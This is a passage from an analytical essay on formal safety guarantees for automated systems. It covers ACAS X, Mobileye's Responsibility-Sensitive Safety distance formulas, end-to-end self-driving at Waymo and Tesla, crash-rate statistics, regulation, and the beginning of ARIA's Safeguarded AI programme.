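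Later work removed some of these restrictions. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treats an encounter as a game in which the intruder makes its own decisions. It identifies conditions under which the pilot has a manoeuvre that prevents a collision, whatever the intruder does within its limits. This approach covers many more encounters, but the pilot still has to carry out the right manoeuvre to avoid a collision.

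Pilots do not always follow the advice. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, TCAS told one crew to climb while an air traffic controller told them to descend. They descended, and so did the other aircraft, whose crew was following its own TCAS. The collision killed 71 people. In a notice subtitled "Fly the RA" (resolution advisory), the FAA tells pilots to follow TCAS advisories. A rule like this makes the model's assumption about pilots more accurate without any change to the model.

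### Why so little detail was enough

Several features of aviation make a simple model adequate. Most encounters involve two aircraft, and aircraft usually fly in straight lines. Their motion follows known equations, and an airliner cannot suddenly jump 100 feet. An encounter lasts about a minute at most, so errors have little time to build up. Pilots train to respond to a short list of advisories in an agreed way, and two equipped aircraft can coordinate so that one climbs while the other descends. The specification is also unusually clear, because anyone with accurate positions can measure whether two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

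Premise 3 therefore does not hold in this domain. The checking model had no probabilities and represented aircraft behaviour much more crudely than ACAS X does, yet it exposed advice that would have turned a safe pass into a near collision. It could do this because it included the few quantities that determine whether two aircraft get too close. Its success gives little reason to expect the same for an AI system that writes code or gives advice, where nobody has a comparable list of quantities. Driving falls between these cases. Cars also obey known physics, but they have many more vehicles nearby and much less room.

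## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: a hand-written rule for safe driving

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formulas for how far a self-driving car must stay from other road users and what it must do when the distance gets too short. Three researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published it in 2017. They wrote the formulas by hand, using the physics of braking and a few assumptions about how other people drive.

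*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) argues that test driving cannot show that a car is safe enough. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. If society expects machines to be a thousand times safer, confirming that would take more than a billion hours, or about 30 billion miles. The test would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

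Testing in simulation would be cheaper than testing on the road, but "On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" argues that validating the simulator is just as hard as validating the driving software. A simulator might perfectly predict the accident rate of one version of the software. The next version might very rarely do something odd that confuses human drivers, and the simulator may not model that confusion. MuZero's learned model was similarly unreliable for unfamiliar policies.

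### Five rules and two distances

RSS starts from five rules of common sense:

1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Give right of way, but do not insist on taking it.
4. Be careful where you cannot see far.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

These rules interpret the duty of care, a legal principle that people must take reasonable care not to harm others. RSS defines reasonable care with numbers, whereas courts decide what is reasonable case by case.

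For two cars on the same road, RSS defines a safe distance lengthwise and a safe distance sideways. The sideways distance leaves room for both cars to accelerate towards each other for a short response time before they correct their steering. A situation is dangerous only if both distances are too short. Two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are very close lengthwise, but this is not dangerous while they keep a safe distance sideways.

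When a situation becomes dangerous, the rule requires the drivers to make a "proper response". If one car is too close behind another, it must brake after the response time and keep braking until the distance is safe or it has stopped. If two cars are side by side and one drifts toward the other, the drifting car must stop moving sideways.

### How far behind is safe

The formula for the safe following distance uses six quantities:

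- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time.
- b_min is the least it will brake afterwards.
- b_max is the most the front car will brake.

In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes at b_max and stops after v_f²/(2·b_max). Meanwhile the rear car keeps accelerating for the whole response time. It covers v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 and reaches a speed of v_r + ρ·a. Then it brakes at b_min, which takes another (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min). To avoid a collision, the front car must be ahead by at least the difference between the two stopping distances:

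d = max(0, v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max))

Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 3 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s².

| Rear car's braking (b_min) | Rear car stops after | Front car stops after | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 98 m | 56 m | 42 m |
| 4 m/s² | 139 m | 56 m | 83 m |

Comparing stopping distances is enough only if b_min is smaller than b_max. In that case, once the front car is slower, it stays slower until it stops, so the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped. If the rear car brakes harder, the cars can collide before either stops, as Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) point out in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. Suppose the rear car in the example brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 4. The formula gives a safe distance of zero, but the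 cars will collide unless they start at least 2.4 metres apart. Koopman and his co-authors, whose work Intel funded, added a term for such cases. They could find and fix the mistake because the rule was explicit, as Stockfish's developers did with the rule for threefold repetition.

### Why nobody crashes if everybody complies

The proof works by induction. A parked car has not yet hit anyone from behind, so the situation is safe when it sets off. If the situation stays safe, there is no collision, because cars have to be dangerously close before they can touch. If it becomes dangerous, the rear car begins its proper response as soon as the gap becomes too short, and by the formula it still has enough room to stop. It then either gets back to a safe distance or stops and waits until the distance is safe. The cars thus reach another safe moment without a collision, and the argument repeats.

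A car has to apply the rules to each of its neighbours separately and then obey the strictest limit. This works because the proper responses never contradict each other. If RSS also required drivers to speed up when someone approached too fast from behind, a car could have to accelerate and brake at the same time. Because the responses don't conflict, ten nearby cars require only ten short checks, rather than an analysis of every combination of ten drivers. This kind of separation keeps the work required by a large formal model from growing much faster than its size.

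The 2017 proof was done on paper. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proved the following-distance rule in KeYmaera X, a newer version of the theorem prover used for ACAS X. It also translated the model into runnable code in a way that preserves the proof.

If every road user complies with RSS, there are no collisions, a result Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors call "utopia". A car that complies when others don't has a weaker guarantee. It will not hit the car ahead, as long as that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max. But if it is in the middle lane with cars on all sides, it can do nothing when one of them steers into it, and RSS guarantees only that the complying car is not at fault.

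The difference between blame and harm is clearest for pedestrians. Suppose a car has a green light and a pedestrian steps out against a red one. If the car can still stop, it must. If it is already too close and hits the pedestrian, RSS does not hold the car responsible. The safety specification therefore requires only that the car never cause an accident. This makes it possible to prove something useful without predicting what other people will do, but a passenger or a pedestrian might have wanted a guarantee that the car would never be in an accident.

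### How the parameters affect safety and traffic

The proof guarantees safety only if real cars stay within the limits it assumes. Suppose a car follows at 42 metres, a distance calculated on the assumption that the car ahead can brake at 8 m/s² at most. If the car ahead has better tyres and brakes at 10 m/s², its stopping distance is 11 metres shorter, and the rear car hits it at about 42 km/h.

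Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this problem. A driver cannot know how good the brakes of the car ahead are. A high value of b_max covers more cars but makes driving extremely defensive. With no limit, the follower would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and would need 98 metres in the example instead of 42. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should choose the values, because the values determine what drivers may expect of one another.

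Longer following distances also reduce the number of cars a road can carry. If each car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the required distance, a lane at 30 metres per second carries about 2,300 cars an hour with a gap of 42 metres, but only about 1,200 with a gap of 83. Chai, Zeng and colleagues (2020) say that the long following distances of RSS reduce traffic efficiency. In *Vision Zero* (2019), the inventors of RSS argued that it could eliminate accidents without reducing the flow of traffic, and that they designed it to allow agile driving. The example suggests that maintaining the flow of traffic under RSS depends on good brakes and fast responses.

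### A safety layer over any planner

A self-driving car's planner may be a neural network with millions of parameters, and proving that it always obeys RSS would be very hard. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes an alternative called the simplex architecture, which has three parts:

- The planner drives most of the time and can be any program, learned or not.
- A simple backup controller carries out the proper response.
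- A switch checks the safe distance and gives control to the backup just before the distance becomes too short. It returns control to the planner once the distance is safe again.

Engineers then have to verify only the switch and the backup, not the planner, because the formula already assumes the planner does the worst it can during the response time, which is to accelerate at *a*. A company could replace its planner with a much larger network and keep the same proof.

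This arrangement bears on the objection's third premise. Suppose a learned planner would follow a lorry at 30 metres because it has correctly predicted that the lorry won't brake. The safety layer makes no such prediction and requires 42 metres. It cannot distinguish this safe plan from a dangerous one, which fits the premise. But rejecting the plan only makes the car follow 12 metres further back, and a crude model remains useful when rejecting some good plans does little harm.

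The layer protects the car only in situations for which someone has written a rule. Hasuo notes that the number of driving scenarios is huge and that each new rule needs its own proof. In situations that no rule covers, the planner operates without a safety guarantee. Hasuo still thinks the work is worthwhile, because each proof remains valid and the collection of proved rules can only grow.

Researchers have since tried to make such layers less abrupt. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), the safety layer sends the locations of verified obstacles to the learned planner, so that the planner can choose another path before the layer has to override it. The safety layer also uses the planner's estimate of the lane boundaries to determine whether an obstacle is in the car's own lane. This avoids unnecessary braking, but the guarantee now depends on a learned component estimating those boundaries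 correctly.

*CoSafe* (2026) reports that another safety layer reduced safety violations by 87.8 percent across several learned driving systems in simulation. The cars also completed more of their routes, so the layer did not reduce violations simply by stopping them.

### RSS on recorded traffic

If careful human drivers broke RSS all the time, a car that obeyed it might not fit into normal traffic. Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019), in *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles*, checked 29 recorded highway scenarios with an average of 48 cars each. Assuming a response time of 0.5 seconds, they found violations in 5.9 percent of monitored trajectories. The figure rose to 12.3 percent when they added a rule for pairs of cars that were already too close when the recording began.

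They then varied the parameters in one busy scenario and counted the violations. The stricter settings assume that cars may accelerate harder, front cars may brake harder, and drivers brake less hard in response to danger.

| Assumptions | Response in 0.3 s | Response in 0.5 s | Response in 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 20 | 33 | 435 |
| Standard | 90 | 204 | 606 |
| Strict | 261 | 583 | 902 |

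The same drivers look careful or reckless depending on the settings. Much of the increase comes from the sideways rule. Under the standard assumptions, two cars driving straight ahead need 1.9 metres between them if they respond in half a second, but about 24 metres if they take 2 seconds. That is the width of almost seven lanes, so any two cars side by side count as too close. The lenient row assumes that the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more and the front car at 5 or less, a case the original proof does not cover.

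Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) formalized German rules for dual carriageways, including a related safe-distance rule, in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*. They tested the rules on recorded traffic and found errors in some of their definitions.

*Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (Hassanin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether RSS would have helped in real near-crashes. It used 6,146 car-following scenarios from recorded driving in Shanghai, including 223 near-crashes, and compared the human drivers with two automatic speed controllers that had RSS built in. The controllers with RSS made at least 80 percent of the near-crashes less severe, though some of that improvement may have come from the controllers rather than from RSS.

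Hassanin and his co-authors also found RSS too conservative and shortened its distances. The original formula assumes the rear car accelerates as hard as it can before it brakes. They instead used the car's latest measured acceleration, or zero if it was slowing down, and added a small gap for when both cars have stopped. For a car holding a steady speed in the earlier example, this would reduce the distance from 42 to 34 metres, plus the small gap. With one of the controllers, the shortest time to collision averaged 4.08 seconds across most of the near-crashes, compared with 1.65 for the human drivers. But the shorter distance is provably safe only if the rear car accelerates no harder than assumed before it brakes, and someone would have to build that limit into the controller.

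### From a formula to a standard

Mobileye hoped that regulators and other companies would adopt RSS. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* presents RSS as a starting point for discussion and warns that obeying the letter of traffic law does not ensure low risk.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) began work on a standard, IEEE 2846, with RSS as its starting point. According to Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS*, the working group under Intel's Jack Weast aimed for a mathematical model that people could verify and adjust for different regions.

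The IEEE (2022) standard is more modest. It lists the assumptions about other road users that developers must at least consider when they build a safety model, such as how hard a car ahead might brake. It is technology-neutral, so companies can use a model other than RSS. IEEE states that the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system. A companion document from 2024, IEEE 3321, suggests ways to choose values for the assumptions. The industry has therefore agreed more on which assumptions a safety model should include than on a formula or its numbers.

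RSS also appears in other work on assessing self-driving cars. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) treats distances derived from RSS as one way to set the limits in J3237, a document on safety metrics. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts RSS for cars that hand some driving functions to outside computers. *ScenePilot* (2026) uses a looser version of RSS to generate difficult test scenarios, because the original distances rule out many situations that a good driver could still handle.

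### Sensor errors, ice and hidden children

The safe-distance proof assumes that the positions and speeds of other cars are known. If a sensor's error has a known limit, engineers can add a margin to the safe distance. In the earlier example, if the front car is moving 1 metre per second slower than measured, the car behind needs about 4 metres more. Hasuo describes research on rules that tolerate such errors. But a larger margin doesn't help if the car fails to detect a pedestrian at all.

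Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors deal with detection separately, by requiring at least two independent sensing systems. If each system missed an object once in 32,000 hours and their failures were independent, both would miss it about once in a billion hours. Engineers could test each system on roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving, which is far more practical than a billion. But fog or heavy snow could blind both systems at once, and then multiplying their failure rates would underestimate the risk.

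Weather also changes how well cars brake. Koopman and his co-authors calculated safe distances at 25 metres per second for different levels of grip. If both cars have fairly good brakes and grip, the distance is about 40 metres. If the car behind is on ice and the one ahead can brake very hard, it is 727 metres. Nobody would accept a car that kept that distance on a dry summer day. The surface can also change during braking, for example where a lorry has spilled a slippery load.

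Their solution is to divide driving conditions into many small sets, each with its own limits on braking, and to prove safety separately within each. The car then has to judge which set it is in. Near a bridge in freezing weather, for example, it could switch to the limits for ice before detecting any. The proofs stay exact, and the uncertainty is now in the choice of set, where engineers can estimate it. Koopman and colleagues don't claim that this eliminates the uncertainty.

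RSS has to make a similar compromise when a car's view is blocked. If the car had to allow for a vehicle approaching at any speed from behind a building, it could never pull out of a side street. RSS therefore lets the car assume a maximum speed for hidden vehicles. It also lets the car assume that no pedestrian will step out from behind a parked vehicle when there is too little room to stop. Koopman and his co-authors agree that treating every parked vehicle as if it hid a child about to run out would bring traffic to a standstill, but they want the car to slow down when there is evidence of danger, such as a ball rolling into the street.

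When views are obstructed, a crash may have no culprit under RSS. Suppose the car ahead swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle, and the car behind cannot stop in time. The driver behind is not at fault, because RSS allowed them to assume that the driver ahead was keeping a safe distance from whatever was in front. The driver who swerved broke the rules but did not hit anything.

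What counts as reasonable also differs between places. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the line that RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving as dependent on what a particular society accepts. Weast (2020), in *Metrics and Assumptions in Safety Assurance*, calls the unwritten rules of the road flexible. Researchers have responded by fitting the parameters to local driving. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) used 200 risky cut-ins from Shanghai, and *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021) used recordings from Los Angeles. The fitted parameters describe how people in a city drive, but they don't establish how much risk those people should accept.

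Cut-ins are hard for a cautious car because other drivers tend to move into the long gap it leaves. If a driver cuts in too closely, RSS first requires that driver to stop moving sideways. If the driver carries on, the cautious car must brake or swerve, provided it can avoid the crash without causing another. It then has to drop back to restore the gap, which makes room for another driver to cut in. RSS allows some lane changes that make other drivers react, because a car that could change lanes only when nobody else had to react would block traffic. How often a compliant car has to brake for others therefore depends partly on how many drivers around it also comply.

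## End-to-end driving and the place left for explicit safety rules

A safety layer such as RSS can sit on top of any planner, including a learned one. Self-driving companies now use neural networks for most of their driving, but they disagree about how much a separate layer should check.

### From four modules to one training process

The older design has four stages. Perception turns sensor readings into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object will go, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking.

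Engineers decided what information each stage passed to the next. For a nearby car, this information might include its type, its speed and whether it was signalling. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that such a list is likely to keep useless details and drop crucial ones. A pedestrian who glances over their shoulder may be about to cross, but the planner can't use that clue if the list omits it.

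Engineers also built or trained each stage separately. A perception network trained to locate people might get the same penalty for a half-metre error whether the person is stepping off the kerb or sitting on a bench. In end-to-end training, developers instead score the final output, for example by comparing the planned path with the one a good human driver took:

loss = Σ |planned position at time t − driver's position at time t|²

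Training then passes the error back through the whole network and adjusts each part according to how much it contributed. A mistake about the person on the bench now hardly matters, because it doesn't change the car's path.

Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, told an interviewer that "end-to-end" describes how a network is trained, and that such a network can still have modules.

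### What five companies learn and what they check

Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end network that takes in camera images, maps and the car's own motion. It sells the result as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which requires an attentive driver. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, calls the system "incompatible with traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". The main check it describes is the human driver, whose attention the car monitors. Automatic emergency braking evidently stays on as well, since Tesla counts how often it activates while FSD is driving.

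Wayve, a British company founded in 2017, also trains one network for the whole task. Its published diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", but Understanding AI found no explanation of what this does. The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor, mentions a "safety-by-design architecture" in its announcement of Wayve's 2026 funding but doesn't describe any rules.

Waymo uses three large components that it trains together. The first fuses camera, radar and lidar data (lidar measures distance with lasers) and reacts quickly. The second, a vision-language model, reasons more slowly about unusual scenes. The third predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths for the car. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the components exchange learned lists of numbers and also produce readable descriptions of objects and roads, which a separate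 layer uses to validate each path.

That layer is less like RSS than it sounds. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes it as an "AI-based safety system" that checks paths against physical limits and traffic laws, using techniques such as reinforcement learning. A learned system may therefore be determining whether a path breaks the human-written laws.

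Mobileye combines several learned components with engineered ones and keeps RSS as an explicit limit. Nvidia, which supplies driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, runs an end-to-end network alongside a conventionally built safety system.

| Company | What drives | What checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | one network | human driver, automatic emergency braking |
| Wayve | one network | a safety subsystem whose workings are unpublished |
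| Waymo | three components trained together | AI-based layer that applies physical limits and traffic laws |
| Mobileye | several learned and engineered components | RSS |
| Nvidia | one network | parallel conventional safety system |

### Reasons for dropping rules and for keeping them

Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, cites Sutton's essay in a post quoted in the blog essay *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, writing that end-to-end learning is "on the correct side of scaling w.r.t. the bitter lesson". Tesla has the data for this approach. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that Tesla's cars can supply the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day.

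Elluswamy also argues that human values are very hard to write as code. In one of Tesla's examples, a car must either drive through a large puddle or briefly enter the oncoming lane, which is clearly empty. A rule against entering that lane would force the car through the puddle. A programmer could add an exception, but would then have to define how large a puddle justifies it and how far ahead the road must be clear.

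The blog essay replies that a network trained to imitate drivers can learn the wrong cause. Drivers often brake when the brake lights ahead come on, but both drivers may be responding to a red traffic light. A network that learned only to respond to brake lights might brake hard when the driver ahead tapped the pedal by mistake.

Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive and one of the inventors of RSS, describes the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance. Readers discuss his argument in the forum thread *AI in Tesla's FSD/Robottaxi and Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"*. Bias is the error that remains however much data a system gets, because its design cannot represent the best behaviour. Variance is the error that comes from learning from limited data. Built-in structure usually increases bias and reduces variance. Sutton's lesson amounts to a bet that data will eventually make variance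 small, so that less structured systems outperform more structured ones. But even Tesla's data may contain few examples of any one kind of rare accident.

Waymo accepts much of Sutton's argument. It now prefers a few large models to many small ones, so that data can replace what it calls "brittle human priors". But its software chief, Srikanth Thirumalai, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that purely end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar. Axios notes that the safety standards Waymo recommends would also favour Waymo, which has a long head start in testing. Still, Waymo has some direct experience with end-to-end driving through its research model EMMA, which planned paths directly from camera images. EMMA handled complicated scenes well, but it judged distances poorly and needed a lot of computation.

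Explicit rules also need specific quantities as inputs. The RSS formula uses the speeds of two cars and the gap between them, so nobody can apply it to a network that outputs only a steering angle. Waymo's readable list of objects provides those quantities. A company with a single network could get them from a second perception system, but it would then have to build and test part of the older design again.

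### Waymo's 271 million driverless miles

Waymo has by far the strongest published safety record. Its data cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas, up to June 2026. They compare its cars' crashes, regardless of fault, with those expected from average human drivers over the same distance.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
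| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The bottom row corresponds to about 3 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo based the human rates on police records from the same areas and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raised the human rate for injury crashes to account for the roughly 32 percent that people don't report. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's would still be 74 percent lower.

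The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reached a similar result with less data in its own analysis, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read the reports of 736 crashes from several companies and kept those that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. Its rate ranged from 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix to 4 percent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

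*Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study, reports in its abstract that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did, so following too closely is not Waymo's main problem. Other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind only 40 percent less often than they hit human-driven cars. RSS would not have prevented those crashes, because it restricts only the car that uses it.

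No other company has comparable figures. IIHS points out that US companies have to report crashes but not the miles they drive, and that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage.

Tesla's figures are for supervised driving, in which the driver can take over before a crash, so they measure the driver and the network together. Depending on the type of road, cars using FSD had 40 to 69 percent fewer major collisions per mile than Teslas driven manually with active safety features. Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for weather, traffic or time of day, so some of the difference may be due to drivers using FSD more when driving was easy.

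Tesla has also begun to drive without supervision, and has covered one million miles this way according to a vendor's blog post, Basenor's *Tesla AI VP Ashok Elluswamy*. Human drivers would have only about 0.2 serious crashes over that distance at the rate in Waymo's comparison, so even a perfect record would be weak evidence of safety. Wayve is further behind, as its rides with Uber in Britain were still supervised when they launched in September 2026, according to the University of Warwick's *WMG Professor welcomes Wayve-Uber announcement on autonomous rides* (2026).

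### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Deaths are much rarer than injuries. In the United States there is roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles of driving, about a third of the rate that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assumed. If a fleet has fatal crashes at a rate r per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without one is

e^(−rn)

A fleet with no fatal crashes must drive about 3/r miles to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate of fatal crashes is below r per mile. If the rate were r, the chance of driving that far without a fatal crash would be about 5 percent.

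| Claim | Miles needed with no fatal crash | Miles needed with one |
|---|---|---|
| Better than human drivers | 300 million | 474 million |
| Ten times better | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

Waymo's 271 million miles would therefore be slightly too few to support even the easiest claim, even if none of its cars had been in a fatal crash. Waymo's figures combine deaths with serious injuries, which are common enough to measure.

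The record also covers many versions of Waymo's software, but a strict test would have to start again after every software change, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued.

A mileage record also covers only the conditions in which the cars drove. Waymo's cities had little snow, and the human benchmark leaves out freeways. Within those conditions, the record includes whatever happened, even if nobody had thought of modelling it. The RSS proof, by contrast, covers everything within its assumed limits but gives no estimate of how often real traffic goes outside them.

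Waymo relies on a safety case, not these figures alone, to decide whether to release new software. A safety case is a structured argument that the remaining risk is reasonable, supported by test results and expert judgement. It can include a proof, but most of the evidence is usually empirical.

### Closed lanes, a rolling roadblock and hand signals

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 in California, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another Waymo tried to overtake police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic and briefly drove onto the shoulder, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

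California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that it was the second such halt that year. The company later issued two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. One was issued because cars had entered closed freeway lanes eleven times between 1 October and 9 November, and the other because cars had failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

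A following-distance rule would not have kept the cars out of the construction zone. An empty closed lane has no vehicle to follow, so RSS would not have intervened until a car got close to a worker or a machine. It could then have made the car brake if the sensors had detected the obstacle. The necessary rule, "do not enter a closed lane", is easy to write, but the car has to work out from cones, signs and parked trucks that a lane is closed. Researchers had the same difficulty defining a pedestrian. Road authorities could help by publishing a live map of closures, which would give the rule an input that doesn't depend on the car's cameras, though only for closures that somebody had entered.

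Responding correctly to the rolling roadblock required understanding what the police were doing. A planner that ignores this treats a slow police car like any other slow car, and RSS allows overtaking if the distances are safe. A ban on driving on the shoulder would have stopped the manoeuvre. Waymo's validation layer is supposed to enforce traffic laws, so either its rules allowed driving on the shoulder in that situation or it failed to detect the violation. Waymo has reason to allow some exceptions, since a car may need the shoulder to avoid a crash.

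Obeying hand signals depends even less on distance. The car must recognise who is directing traffic, interpret the gesture and keep obeying it even if the light turns green. In August, Waymo had used an officer's hand signals as an example of why it needed a vision-language model. Rivers reports that Waymo had corrected this fault with a software update by the time it filed the November recall.

The problem with closed lanes was harder to fix. Waymo had recalled thousands of cars earlier in the year after some drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. At the end of November, its only remedy was still to keep its cars off freeways. That is a hand-written rule, and a very reliable one, because a car that knows where it is can easily check whether a road is a freeway.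 But like an overcautious world model, it also rules out all the safe freeway trips.

The DMV acted on a danger that Waymo's per-mile crash rates had not shown, since none of the eleven closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury.

### What regulators ask for

UN regulations, which the European Union and many other countries apply, include some explicit rules. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that drive themselves on motorways while a driver stands ready to take over. As adopted, it requires the car to avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in visibly, as long as the time to collision is more than

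v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. At 10 metres per second, this is about 1.2 seconds, or 12 metres. The formula allows 0.35 seconds to react and assumes braking at 6 m/s². Like RSS, it is a small hand-written model of braking, but the regulator uses it to set a test that any system can take, whether learned or not.

UN Regulation 171 covers systems such as Tesla's FSD, where the driver remains responsible. Tesla has asked for five exemptions from it. One would let the car corner harder than the regulation allows, and another would let it sometimes exceed the speed limit to keep up with traffic. Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law permits such exemptions if the manufacturer shows that the new technology is at least as safe as the rules require. As evidence, Tesla offers collision statistics and more than 230,000 scenario tests in six European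 cities, with a pass rate above 99 percent. The Netherlands approved FSD in April 2026, according to Basenor's *Elon Musk's FSD Vision*.

In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation for driving systems that need no driver. The draft relies mainly on safety cases. Manufacturers would also have to pass an audit of how they manage safety, undergo tests and report problems after release. The draft does not require a formal proof.

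The US federal government does not approve driving software before release. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, report crashes and recall cars with safety defects. California also requires permits, and it restricted Waymo's in November. The restriction will remain until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*.

### Does the shift support the objection?

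Evidence on driving ability strongly supports the objection's first premise. Companies with very different designs have concluded that data represent traffic better than their engineers' lists do, and Waymo's crash record shows that a mostly learned system can drive more safely than people.

The bitter lesson objection is weaker when applied to safety evidence. Regulators and companies rely on mileage, tests and safety cases, but learning did not displace formal proofs, which had never been the main evidence that a whole car was safe. Explicit limits also remain in use at companies that otherwise rely heavily on learning. Waymo's record isn't enough to show how much those limits contribute to safety, because Waymo also has more types of sensor than Tesla, detailed maps and years of driverless experience. Waymo could provide evidence by publishing how often its validation layer rejects a path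 and what happens in simulation when the car follows the rejected path.

Even that test would depend partly on learning. Waymo's simulator, introduced in Waymo (2026), is a learned world model, and much of the system that grades its driving is also learned. Both are built on the same foundation model as the driver. If that model doesn't recognise an unusual lane closure, the simulator may never generate one and the grader may not detect the mistake. A hand-written check is less likely to miss the same cases, but only if it gets its information about the road from a source other than that model.

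## Safeguarded AI: a research programme planned around the objection

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme that runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. David Dalrymple, the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, designed it to put that paper's framework into practice.

Dalrymple planned for the bitter lesson objection from the start. In the programme's first thesis, which ARIA published in 2024, he writes that people cannot hard-code the language for describing the world, as early AI researchers had imagined. He quotes Sutton's advice to build in only the "meta-methods" that can find and capture the world's complexity. In the programme, AI systems would draft the world models, and human experts would audit them.

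The product would be a "gatekeeper". General AI systems would help experts write a world model and a safety specification, search for proofs, and train a network for one job. A backup policy with stronger guarantees would take over whenever the verifier could not approve the network's proposed action.

### One language for a power grid and an epidemic

Dalrymple's answer to Sutton depends on the difference between an ontology and a meta-ontology. An ontology lists the kinds of things in the world and how they can be related. For a power grid, it might contain power stations, cables and homes, and the relation "supplies". Nobody could use it to describe an epidemic, because it has no entry for an infected person. A modeller could add infections, lockdowns and vaccines, but the list would never be complete.

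A meta-ontology specifies only the form a model must take. Ordinary differential equations are one of ARIA's examples. They require some quantities and a rule for how fast each one changes, but the quantities could be voltages, infections or something else.

Suppose the meta-ontology says that every model has a state, a rule for updating it, and inputs and outputs that can be connected to other models. Two teams could then write these models separately:

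- **Epidemic:** infections grow by 30 percent a week, or shrink by 20 percent a week during a lockdown. A lockdown starts when infections pass 100,000.
- **Power grid:** midday demand is 30 to 34 gigawatts, or 25 to 29 during a lockdown. Wind, solar and nuclear plants produce up to 28.

The epidemic model's output, "lockdown" or "no lockdown", is an input to the grid model. If there are 80,000 infections today, there will be 104,000 next week, and a lockdown will start. Demand could then fall to 25 gigawatts while the plants produce 28, so the grid operator would have to store 3 gigawatts or switch some plants off. An engineer who used the grid model alone and assumed no lockdown could have proved that this surplus was impossible. The link between lockdowns and electricity demand is ARIA's example, but the numbers here are invented.

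The language must also express what counts as harm. One specification in the thesis limits the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing.

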